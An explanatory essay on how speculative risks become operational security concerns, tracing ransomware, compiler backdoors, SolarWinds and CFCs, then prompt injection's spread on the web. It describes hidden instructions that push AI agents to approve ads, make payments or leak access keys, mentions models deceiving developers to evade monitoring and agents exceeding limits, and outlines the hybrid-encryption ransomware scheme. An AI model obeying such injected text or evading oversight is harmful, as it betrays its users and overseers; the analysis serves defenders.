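# How speculative AI risks become security problems, and how to decide which to prepare for

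## When does a speculative risk become a security concern?

A speculative risk is a harm that people have argued could happen, or have modelled, but that nobody has observed outside research. Artificial intelligence (AI) has many such risks. Researchers have written for years about AI systems that escape all human control, and about chatbots that help a novice build a biological weapon. Some speculative risks never materialise, while others become ordinary work for security teams, the people who protect an organisation's computers and data. A risk becomes an operational security concern when an organisation gives it an owner, a budget, monitoring and a response plan.

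The evidence on AI risks is uneven, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that more than 100 experts helped to guide. The report finds robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but the evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

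Two more terms describe the stages between a worry and a routine problem. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm, or unauthorised access to someone's systems, outside a contained test. A precursor is an observed event, such as a near miss, that shows that part of a feared chain of events can already happen. For example, if a mail filter blocks a confidential file that an AI model was about to send to a stranger, the event is a precursor but not an incident, because the model tried to send the file but no harm resulted. A test can also reach outsiders by mistake, so it may be unclear whether it was contained. This became a practical question in July 2026, when agents (AI models that take a series of actions with software tools to complete a task) exceeded their limits.

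The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define "speculative" differently in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurement settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because observation today is unlikely to reveal whether a war will happen. Nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states is therefore not speculative by their definition, although none has ever happened. The most speculative risk they discuss is catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend.

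The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that a category of "speculative" risks invites people to give those risks the lowest priority. It gives the example of COVID-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps, the "growthers", who extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan, and the "base-raters", who trusted the base rate (the share of comparable feared risks that in fact materialised) and expected the worst scenarios not to happen. The paper complains that people then treated deep uncertainty as if it were evidence of safety. It acknowledges that this warning came true and that others did not, such as the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. Its narrower point holds for either example, since calling a risk speculative describes the evidence for it and leaves open how likely or how large the risk is.

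### Hazards and incidents

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the definitions behind it. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

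- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of the same harms as an AI incident. The two differ only in whether the harm occurred. Perset and Aranda also grade incidents by severity. A death makes an incident serious, and a serious incident becomes a disaster when it disrupts a community or society in a way that may exceed its capacity to cope.

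"Hazard" is a much broader term than "precursor". Perset and Aranda use it for near misses, but also for AI-related risks in general that could lead to incidents. For example, the OECD monitor's entry *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* covers a warning from the security company Rubrik that businesses were adopting AI agents faster than they were building controls for them. According to the AI-generated explanation beside the entry, it is labelled a "hazard" because the article contained a forecast and concerns but no actual harm. The blocked email would get the same label as Rubrik's forecast, though only the email shows any part of the harm happening. A rise in the number of hazards may mean that accidents are getting closer, or only that more people are writing about the risks.

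The numbers also depend on how the monitor collects its cases. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. As a check, they also sort each article individually, and the majority label decides. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard. The OECD accepts that the monitor probably catches only a subset of what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about the AI Incident Database, a separate collection that also relies on news reports and so depends on what journalists choose to cover.

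The two trackers produce very different totals, and neither total measures how often AI does harm. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives Stanford University figures showing that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in all of 2025, up from 233 in 2024, while the OECD's monitor recorded 435 in a single month at the start of 2026.

Other definitions of an incident differ on whether harm must occur. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that "did or could have caused harm", which includes near misses. California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced models, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. Three require harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses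 control of it. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test the developer designed to provoke this. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 therefore counts as an incident what is strictly a precursor. The blocked email would be a hazard under the OECD's definition and an incident under Wei and Heim's, and in most cases nobody would have to report it under SB 53.

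### The steps of evidence

Evidence for a risk usually builds up in this order: an argument, a laboratory demonstration, a capability in a released system, a precursor, a first incident, and finally routine occurrence. ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems run by the American non-profit MITRE, uses a shorter version. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter on these grades that lets defenders separate emerging threats from mature ones.

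Prompt injection, in which a model obeys text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction, is a convenient example of how a speculative risk becomes a security concern. A model that reads emails receives them in the same form as its instructions, so a stranger could hide an instruction in an email. An argument like this identifies a possible harm and the assumptions behind it. Critics usually question whether such assumptions hold in any actual system. For example, in a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system access to important decisions before it had proved reliable in smaller ones.

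A laboratory demonstration shows that at least one system behaves in the feared way under conditions that researchers chose. Bengio and colleagues caution that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to real use. They also warn that the risk may still be high when a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, finds nothing, because bugs often escape testers who have limited access or resources. Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently during the test. The "evaluation gap" is the general problem that tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

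Once a released product has the capability, an attacker no longer needs a laboratory. But somebody must still want to use it, and the enabling conditions for harm must be in place, such as a system with an internet connection. For biological weapons, AI systems can already supply expert-level laboratory instructions, but Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how far material barriers still hold back anyone who wants such a weapon.

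A precursor shows that part of the chain leading to a harm can happen in working systems, not just in a laboratory. The remaining links are still untested, since the filter that caught one confidential file may catch all the later ones too. The first incident of actual harm shows that the harm can happen, but it is a poor guide to frequency because a freak event and the start of a wave look alike on the first day. Estimating a yearly rate and an average loss is possible only once the harm occurs routinely and someone collects the data. AI-assisted scams and fake intimate images are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues still find little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

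A risk can skip steps. An attacker who finds a weakness before researchers do can cause an incident without any earlier published argument or demonstration. A risk can also stop at any step because a vendor repairs the flaw, criminals have easier ways to make money, or an enabling condition is missing. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, became routine only once criminals had a convenient way to collect the payment. A long halt is therefore weak evidence that a risk is unreal. The asteroid was different because astronomers could measure it directly.

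### Evidence and treatment

All of these steps are changes in what people know about a risk. People often confuse them with changes in what an organisation does about it.

Alder and Birch are two invented payroll companies. Both use an AI agent that reads incoming email and can open staff records. In January of the first year, researchers publish a demonstration in which a sentence hidden in an email makes such an agent send out private files. By March, Alder has put an engineer in charge of the problem, paid for a tool that logs and limits what the agent sends, and written down whom to call if it fails. The risk is now an operational security concern for Alder, though it is still speculative because no criminal has yet tried the attack.

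A year later, thieves use the attack on a third company and steal its payroll data. The risk is no longer speculative for anyone. Birch's managers read the news but do nothing for two more years. During that time, no one at Birch is responsible for dealing with a known danger, and if its own records leak, its managers cannot claim that the threat was theoretical. Alder and Birch had the same public evidence throughout.

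A risk becomes a security concern at different times for different organisations, and this can happen before the first incident or long after it. In 2025, several AI developers acted before any incident had occurred. Their tests before release could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so the companies released the models with additional safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues report. They had no proof that this help would be enough to build a weapon, but they acted because the possible harm was very large.

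### Two errors and the evidence dilemma

Alder risked a false alarm, which is a warning that leads to costly action against a risk later shown not to exist. The warning Alder acted on would have been a false alarm if the email attack had turned out to be impossible outside the laboratory. Birch risks a missed warning, which is a credible warning that leads to no action before the harm comes. If thieves rob Birch, the warning it didn't act on will be a missed warning.

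Missed warnings are much easier to recognise afterwards than unnecessary defences, because someone has been harmed and there is usually a written record of the warning. When a company has paid for a defence and no harm follows, the danger may have been imaginary, the defence may have worked, or the attackers may not have come yet. The absence of harm also doesn't make the spending a mistake. A one-in-twenty chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss (probability multiplied by size) of $500,000, so it is sensible for a firm to pay $50,000 to remove most of that chance, even though it would probably have lost nothing anyway.

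Governments face the same choice with less freedom to reverse it. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, and evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies vulnerable. The glossary describes the risk of acting early as "ineffective or unnecessary regulations". A rule is unnecessary if the danger turns out not to exist, but it may be ineffective even when the danger is real, because it relies on the wrong defence. Under some current rules, for example, the safety duties that apply to a model depend on how much computing power was used to train it. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the model is in use, so these thresholds may measure the wrong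 thing.

Developers already have some of the missing evidence. They know what safety problems arose while they built a model and how it performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI researchers ask policymakers to set up reporting arrangements that would reveal more of it. The AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will be, but both support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

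Another way to ease the dilemma is to commit in writing, in advance, to taking a specific protective step if someone makes a specific observation. Setting such a trigger lets an organisation decide now and delay the expense. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such frameworks typically take this if-then form. Bengio and colleagues found that they vary in the risks they cover, where they set thresholds, and what happens when a model crosses one.

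## How did theoretical threats become real before AI?

Computer scientists and chemists described several dangers years before anyone was harmed by them. Three well-documented examples are ransomware, tampering with the tools that build software, and the destruction of the ozone layer. The harm came 11 to 46 years after the warning. A common explanation for such gaps, that an enabling condition for the harm was missing, fits some of these cases much better than others.

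### Ransomware

With ransomware, a clumsy incident came before the theory. In 1989, a program now called the AIDS Information Trojan began to circulate. It gave users information about their risk of contracting AIDS, but after the computer had restarted 90 times, it encrypted their data and displayed a demand for a licence fee in return for the key. The program used a symmetric cipher, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. Its author had left that key inside the program, so anyone who took the program apart could recover the key without paying.

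Young and Yung, in *Cryptovirology* (1996), asked whether a virus could do damage that only its author could reverse. They first proved that this is impossible if everyone has unlimited computing power, because the victim has a complete copy of the virus and can work out how to reverse anything its author can. Real computers are limited, however, and public-key encryption relies on this. A public key locks data, a private key unlocks it, and calculating the private key from the public one would take far too long to be practical. An attacker can therefore put the public key in the virus and keep the private key, so a victim who takes the virus apart finds only the public key, which can't unlock the data.

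The simplest version of this attack has a weakness. If the attacker sends the private key to one victim who pays, that victim can publish it and free all the others. Public-key encryption is also slow on large files. Young and Yung solved both problems by combining the two kinds of encryption:

1. The attacker creates a key pair and puts the public key in the virus.
2. On each computer it infects, the virus generates a new random key and encrypts the files with a fast symmetric cipher.
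3. The virus encrypts the random key with the public key, erases the original, and displays the encrypted version with a way to contact the attacker.
4. The victim sends the attacker the encrypted key and the ransom.
5. The attacker uses the private key to recover the random key and sends it back.

The attacker keeps the private key, and the key a victim buys is useless to anyone else. Young and Yung built a working example for Macintosh computers and took precautions to contain it. It was just under 7,000 bytes long and took about 12 seconds to complete its attack, more than half of it spent generating random numbers. They also suggested keeping recent backups, so that a victim has no reason to pay, and having administrators watch for programs that use encryption without a legitimate reason.

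Young and Yung described the reception of their work in a later essay, *The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware* (2017). Some listeners agreed that the threat was real. Others said the attack was pointless because the attacker would gain no more than by deleting the hard drive. They were wrong, since an attacker who deletes the data has nothing left to sell. Still others said that no victim would ever pay. That doubt was more reasonable, because a victim has no guarantee that a criminal will send the key, and no laboratory demonstration could have shown how people would behave. When Young and Yung published a book on the subject in 2004, a reviewer who had written about computer viruses found it of "little practical use" to serious students of malware. The 2017 essay is a weak guide to how common these views were, because Young and Yung wrote it after events had proved them right,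 and it doesn't name the critics.

Victims did pay. Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center in California, for example, paid $17,000 in bitcoin to get its systems back. In their essay, Young and Yung cited an estimate of $1 billion a year for the whole criminal industry. By then, some criminals were selling ransomware as a service to others. In May 2017, a self-spreading program called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries. It exploited a flaw that the US National Security Agency had known about and kept secret. The flaw had since leaked and a fix was available, but many organisations had not installed it.

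The legal response came about 20 years after the 1996 paper. California made it a crime to put ransomware on a computer to extort money. The US health department decided that ransomware which encrypts patients' records counts as a data breach, even if the attacker doesn't copy them. Young and Yung complain that security companies had long been reluctant to describe the attack in detail or discuss defences against it.

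### Was payment the missing condition?

The usual explanation for the long gap is that criminals had no easy, anonymous way to collect a ransom until bitcoin appeared. Young and Yung had connected their attack with digital cash in 1996, when they warned that it could cost victims real dollars "if electronic money is implemented". But the virus they described would find electronic money stored on the victim's computer and lock it up until the victim handed over half. Their later essay presents this as a forecast of today's bitcoin ransoms, which is a generous reading because in 1996 they saw digital cash mainly as something to hold hostage.

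The timing only partly supports the explanation. The technique existed for 13 years before bitcoin began operating in 2009, and large-scale ransomware came afterwards. However, Young and Yung place the steepest rise in the year or so before their 2017 essay, when bitcoin was already several years old. They blame a spiral in which news coverage of attacks attracted more criminals, whose attacks produced more coverage.

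Other conditions had changed too. Around 1995 the typical home computer connected to the internet by dial-up, and only when its owner wanted to check email. People moved files on floppy disks, so malware could reach far fewer machines than it could 20 years later. A business that still kept its records on paper also had less to lose when a computer locked up. WannaCry's wide spread had little to do with payment. It depended on a leaked software flaw and on machines that hadn't been patched.

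The 1989 Trojan is poor evidence on whether the difficulty of collecting payment held ransomware back. Payment was awkward at the time, but the Trojan would have failed even with bitcoin because victims could extract the key. A proper test would compare how often criminals attempted this kind of extortion, and how much they collected, before and after 2009. Young and Yung give no such figures. Easy payment was probably necessary for ransomware to become a large industry, but it was not sufficient, and someone who watched only for easy payment would have expected the wave of attacks too early.

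### The back door in the compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary code that a computer runs. Someone checking a program for hidden tricks will normally read the source code. *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974), written by two US Air Force officers, explained how an intruder could defeat that check on Multics, an operating system that the Air Force was considering for a mixture of secret and top-secret work. The intruder could alter the compiler so that it recognised the core of Multics and added a trap door, or hidden way in, while translating it. Because the compiler's own source code was in the language it translated, the altered compiler could also recognise itself and pass the alteration on to its next version. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost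 perhaps five times as much as their simpler attacks, and remarked that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times more a nominal sum.

Honeywell, which sold Multics, had already turned down an Air Force proposal to improve the system's security because it considered the system secure enough. Karger and Schell (2002) recalled in *Thirty Years Later* that the study was meant to provide evidence that it was not. They also tested whether a manufacturer would ship a trap door without noticing. They planted one in the copy of Multics that developers used at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and made it harmless unless someone changed a single instruction. Honeywell then delivered it to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, when a security audit at General Motors turned up an odd error message. The test confirmed that vendors could distribute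 trap doors unknowingly, but this one could not copy itself, so the compiler attack remained theoretical.

Officials did little in response. In August 1976, the Air Force command responsible ended all its computer security work. The warning about compilers did lead to one rule some years later. To earn the US government's strictest security grade, vendors had to build new versions with a tightly controlled compiler.

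Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, turned the argument into a working program. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he described adding two pieces of code to a compiler. One recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password he had chosen. The other recognised the compiler's own source code and put both pieces back in. After compiling this version, he could delete both pieces from the source code, and the compiler would still add them to every new compiler it built. Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document he could no longer identify, and Karger and Schell sent him a copy of their report.

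Thompson had written the code by June 1975, eight years before the lecture. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a post on the programming blog research!rsc, publishes the code with Thompson's permission and shows it running on a simulated machine. The code is 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. Thompson had also let another group at Bell Labs copy the altered compiler, to see whether they would find the back door. They noticed that something was wrong because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and they ended up with a clean one. According to Thompson, they never found out what the problem was, and the back door spread no further.

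Criminals and spies later attacked software in related ways. In August 2009 security companies discovered Induc, a virus that infected a library in Delphi, a popular programming tool. Every program built with an infected copy of Delphi then carried the virus. F-Secure found that when someone ran one of these programs on another computer with Delphi, it tried to infect that copy too. The security company Sophos received more than 3,000 different infected programs in about a day, according to Cluley's *W32/Induc-A virus being spread by Delphi software houses*. *How clean is clean?* (Schouwenberg, 2009) describes Induc as slightly simpler than Thompson's attack and notes that people had tried to put the idea into practice as early as 1997.

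In 2015, malicious code called XcodeGhost spread through altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps. The installer was nearly 3 gigabytes and slow to download from Apple, so some Chinese developers got it from a local file-sharing service, where somebody had added files to it. When a developer built an app, the altered Xcode inserted code that collected details such as the phone's name, language and network type and sent them to the attacker. Palo Alto Networks reported that at least two infected apps passed Apple's review, partly because the code did nothing very harmful. Checking Xcode's digital signature would have revealed the extra files. Apple removed the infected apps it knew of and helped developers rebuild them with a genuine copy, according to iMore's *XCodeGhost malware*. The idea behind the attack was old, but researchers at Sandia National Laboratories had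 also recently presented the same attack on Xcode. According to Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps*, a news site reported their work in March 2015, the month XcodeGhost first appeared.

The most serious case was the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many US agencies used to manage their networks. Intruders were inside the company's systems by January 2019. That October, SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers an update containing the intruders' test code, and by February 2020 they were ready to add a real back door, according to Krebs on Security (2021). CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the firms that investigated, describes a hidden program that checked every second whether SolarWinds was building Orion. During a build, the program swapped one source file for a version with the back door, then restored the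 original when the build finished. Developers who read their source code afterwards would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed and distributed the finished product.

The US government identified the attackers as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) by GAO, the auditor that reports to Congress. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received the update, and the attackers compromised nine federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. The government issued an emergency directive in December 2020 and set up a group to coordinate the response. GAO found that agencies were often slow to share information with one another.

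Karger and Schell's 1974 report was therefore right about a good deal. Attackers did tamper with the process that turns source code into a product, so reading the source code could not reveal the back door, and vendors did deliver the compromised products to their own customers. Karger and Schell also anticipated the kind of attacker, a foreign intelligence service with a large budget.

The self-copying compiler has not become real in the same way. XcodeGhost added files to a programming tool, and the SolarWinds intruders changed the source code going into the compiler rather than the compiler itself. Neither change could copy itself into a new version of the compiler. Induc came closest because it spread from one developer to another, but it was in a library file that a virus scanner could find. A self-copying compiler leaves no trace in source code, so one could have gone unnoticed. Wheeler's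 2009 dissertation describes a good way to look for one, which is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, and then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the final output will match, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler produces from that source code.

The simplest reason attackers haven't used Thompson's method is that they don't need it. research!rsc observes that developers now routinely download and run code by strangers, and that almost nobody checks that a finished program matches its published source. The broader attack became more attractive because software distribution changed. In 1974 Karger and Schell imagined an intruder intercepting updates in the US Mail, or sending fake ones on forged stationery. By 2020 a single update carrying the vendor's signature could reach thousands of organisations.

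### "Completely theoretical"

In the 1990s Microsoft dismissed a security flaw by saying, "That vulnerability is completely theoretical." The hacker group L0pht put the quote on its website above the slogan "Making the theoretical practical since 1992." The story has become a standard reply to vendors who ignore warnings, but nobody seems sure which flaw Microsoft was talking about.

For *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!*, Jericho asked the people involved. He had remembered the story being about Sendmail, a mail program from a different developer. One member of the group, Space Rogue, thought it concerned the way Windows handled passwords on a network. Another, Weld Pond, suggested Microsoft's software for remote connections but wasn't certain. He also remembered that the group wrote a working attack in response, and that it coined the slogan in about 1995 and backdated it to the year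 the group was founded. A third member, Mudge, later connected the slogan with an article that called the group's password-cracking tool a theoretical risk. Mudge also confirmed a separate argument about Sendmail, whose author had told him in person that the program had no flaws of a certain type.

Calling an attack "theoretical" can mean that it won't work or only that nobody has carried it out yet. A working demonstration disproves the first claim, but it doesn't show that criminals will use the attack, as Thompson's compiler backdoor illustrates.

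### CFCs and the ozone layer

High in the atmosphere, a layer of ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. In the early 1970s the chemist Paul Crutzen and others warned that nitrogen from human activities could destroy ozone, as IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) recounts. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland gave a similar warning about chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs barely react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift up to the ozone layer. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which reacts in two steps:

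Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule, and the second releases the chlorine atom to start again. One atom can repeat the cycle thousands of times, so a small amount of CFCs could destroy a lot of ozone.

Manufacturers objected, correctly at the time, that the forecasts came from models and that nobody had measured any ozone loss caused by CFCs. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. The ban was fairly cheap because other propellants were available, and it did not cover refrigerators or many industrial uses.

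In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Halley station in Antarctica had fallen by about a third. Molina and Rowland had been right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but forecasters had expected gradual thinning around the world, not a deep seasonal hole over Antarctica. Scientists were still debating the cause of the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Aircraft measurements that pointed firmly to chlorine became public only after the signing. In March 1989, ministers meeting in Brussels accepted that production would have to stop completely.

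The spray-can ban came before anyone had measured the predicted loss, and the treaty came after the measurements but before scientists had settled the cause.

Opinions differ on whether this was fast. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) calls the treaty an "immediate global response", although it came 13 years after the warning. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) lists CFCs, along with asbestos, among the hazards on which people acted too late, and expects thousands of extra skin cancers over 50 years as a result. Mégie (2006) also stresses the delay between the early 1970s and the first international rules in the mid-1980s. He accepts that governments adopted strict rules while the science was still very uncertain, but argues that earlier action would have prevented or shortened the damage at a modest extra cost. In *Halocarbons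 and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman attributed the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

Mégie and the European agency have the stronger case, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Each year of delay added gas that would go on destroying ozone long after production stopped, so waiting for certainty had a cost that nobody could later reverse. (Encrypted messages raise a similar problem if someone copies them now to read with a future quantum computer.)

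The ozone layer also shows that enabling conditions don't fully explain how theoretical threats become real. Once factories were releasing CFCs, the damage needed no attacker, payment system or further invention, but the measurements took until 1985.

### What the delays have in common

| Threat | Warning | Harm | Delay | What explains the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware with public-key encryption | 1996 | Widespread by about 2016 | About 20 years | Payment was difficult, and fewer computers were online |
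| Tampering with the tools that build software | 1974 | Induc by 2009, SolarWinds in 2020 | At most 35 years for the first, 46 for SolarWinds | Vendors could not yet send updates to thousands of customers at once |
| A compiler that copies its own back door | 1974 | None in the attacks described here | More than 50 years so far | Attackers have easier methods |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | 1974 | Measured in 1985 | 11 years | The harm built up before anyone detected it |

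Enabling conditions are much easier to identify afterwards. So much changed between 1996 and 2016 that almost any delay in computing would have a plausible explanation. A condition is useful for planning only if somebody names it in advance and then watches for it. Young and Yung came close when they mentioned electronic money, but they did not indicate when it would arrive or how much it would matter.

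The table is also a biased sample, because these cases are famous for the harm that followed. Anyone who studied only ransomware and the ozone layer would conclude that sceptics are nearly always wrong. To find out how often they are wrong, someone would have to start with a list of warnings made before the outcomes were known, including those where no harm followed.

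## Which attacks using or targeting AI moved from papers to incidents?

Between 2013 and 2022, researchers demonstrated or predicted four kinds of attack that use AI or target it. Criminals and spies now use AI to do most of the work of breaking into companies, and fraudsters impersonate people with cloned voices and faces. Prompt injection has led to at least one reported theft, although most attempts so far have been crude. The oldest of the four, a tiny change to an image that makes an AI system misidentify it, has stayed mostly in research for more than a decade. A person intends the harm in all four attacks, unlike when an AI agent exceeds its limits without an attacker.

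### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives a stranger's email or web page in the same form as its own instructions. Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which a stranger typed a command into a web form and the database executed it. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no such separation. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions over the material it reads, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, attributes the weakness largely to this mixing of instructions and data, and says such training reduces known attacks only "to some extent".

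The weakness became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that text supplied by a user could override the instructions given to the language model GPT-3. Within days, the programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection". Pranksters soon used it to get absurd posts out of a Twitter bot that promoted remote work. About five months later, in February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect version, in which the attacker places instructions in material the model will read instead of sending them to it directly. They demonstrated it on a released product, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, showing that hidden text on a web page could make the chatbot try to get personal details from its user.

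### Who puts instructions for AI on web pages?

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common prompt injections are on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of a large crawl from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches came from articles and tutorials about prompt injection, so two reviewers kept only text that worked as an instruction to a machine. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million, and on 285 hosts, about 1 in 87,000.

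Two search engines for internet-connected servers supplied more cases, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The reviewers then labeled each injection by its purpose, sometimes listing more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
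| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, and many seem to have wanted to keep AI crawlers away or waste their time. The most common template told the model to return random numbers. Most of these injections are closer to defence than to crime, though they use the same technique as attacks. The line between the two isn't always clear. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop using an anti-abuse measure that sent AI agents prompts asking for data from the user's own machine.

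Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow injected instructions. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 different injections, each in four formats, asked for summaries and read all 5,200 results. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received pages reduced to plain text, because that format removes the clues that a passage was hidden from human readers. Proprietary commercial models followed the instruction in 0.6% of runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

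Some models failed on long pages before they produced a usable answer, which lowers these rates without showing any resistance. The models had no tools, so the test could not show what a hijacked agent would do. The search relied on known phrases in plain text, so it would have missed disguised wording or a page that shows its injection only to AI visitors. It also didn't cover email. A low rate can be enough for an attacker who pays nothing per attempt. If 10,000 agents visit a page and 0.6% obey, the attacker has hijacked 60 of them.

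Google looked for malicious intent in the same public archive by searching for known phrases, classifying the matches with its Gemini model, and then having people review them. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many more. Most of the people who wrote the pages seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks. In 2025, researchers had published working methods for stealing data, but Google did not find attackers using them in significant numbers.

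Unit 42 has better evidence of criminal intent. In December 2025 it reported a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported case of its kind, but knows of no confirmed success against a working ad checker. The page is therefore an attempted crime and counts as a precursor under the definition used here.

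Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "weaponizing" prompt injection. Its severity grades make the situation look worse than the evidence supports, because they are based on what the attacker requested, not on what happened. A hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database is graded critical even if no system with a database ever read it. Destructive requests like this made up 14.2% of the purposes Unit 42 recorded, while the largest group, at 28.6%, only tried to make the AI produce irrelevant output.

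Attackers also tried to steal money. The security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*). Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling. By July, another security company, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text intended to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for such attacks.

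Researchers were still far ahead of criminals. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams hijacked AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. But *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) describes a real theft, based on Anthropic's account. A Russian-speaking group planted malicious instructions in the system an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, and the system disclosed working access keys for several model providers. This appears to be prompt injection, and it counts as an incident because the group gained something it had no right to. Prompt injection has therefore reached the step of first incidents, but nobody has shown that successful thefts are routine.

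### Should prompt injection still rank first?

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. Its 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, as the two earlier editions did. But prompt injection would not make the top ten if the ranking used only recorded incidents, according to Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

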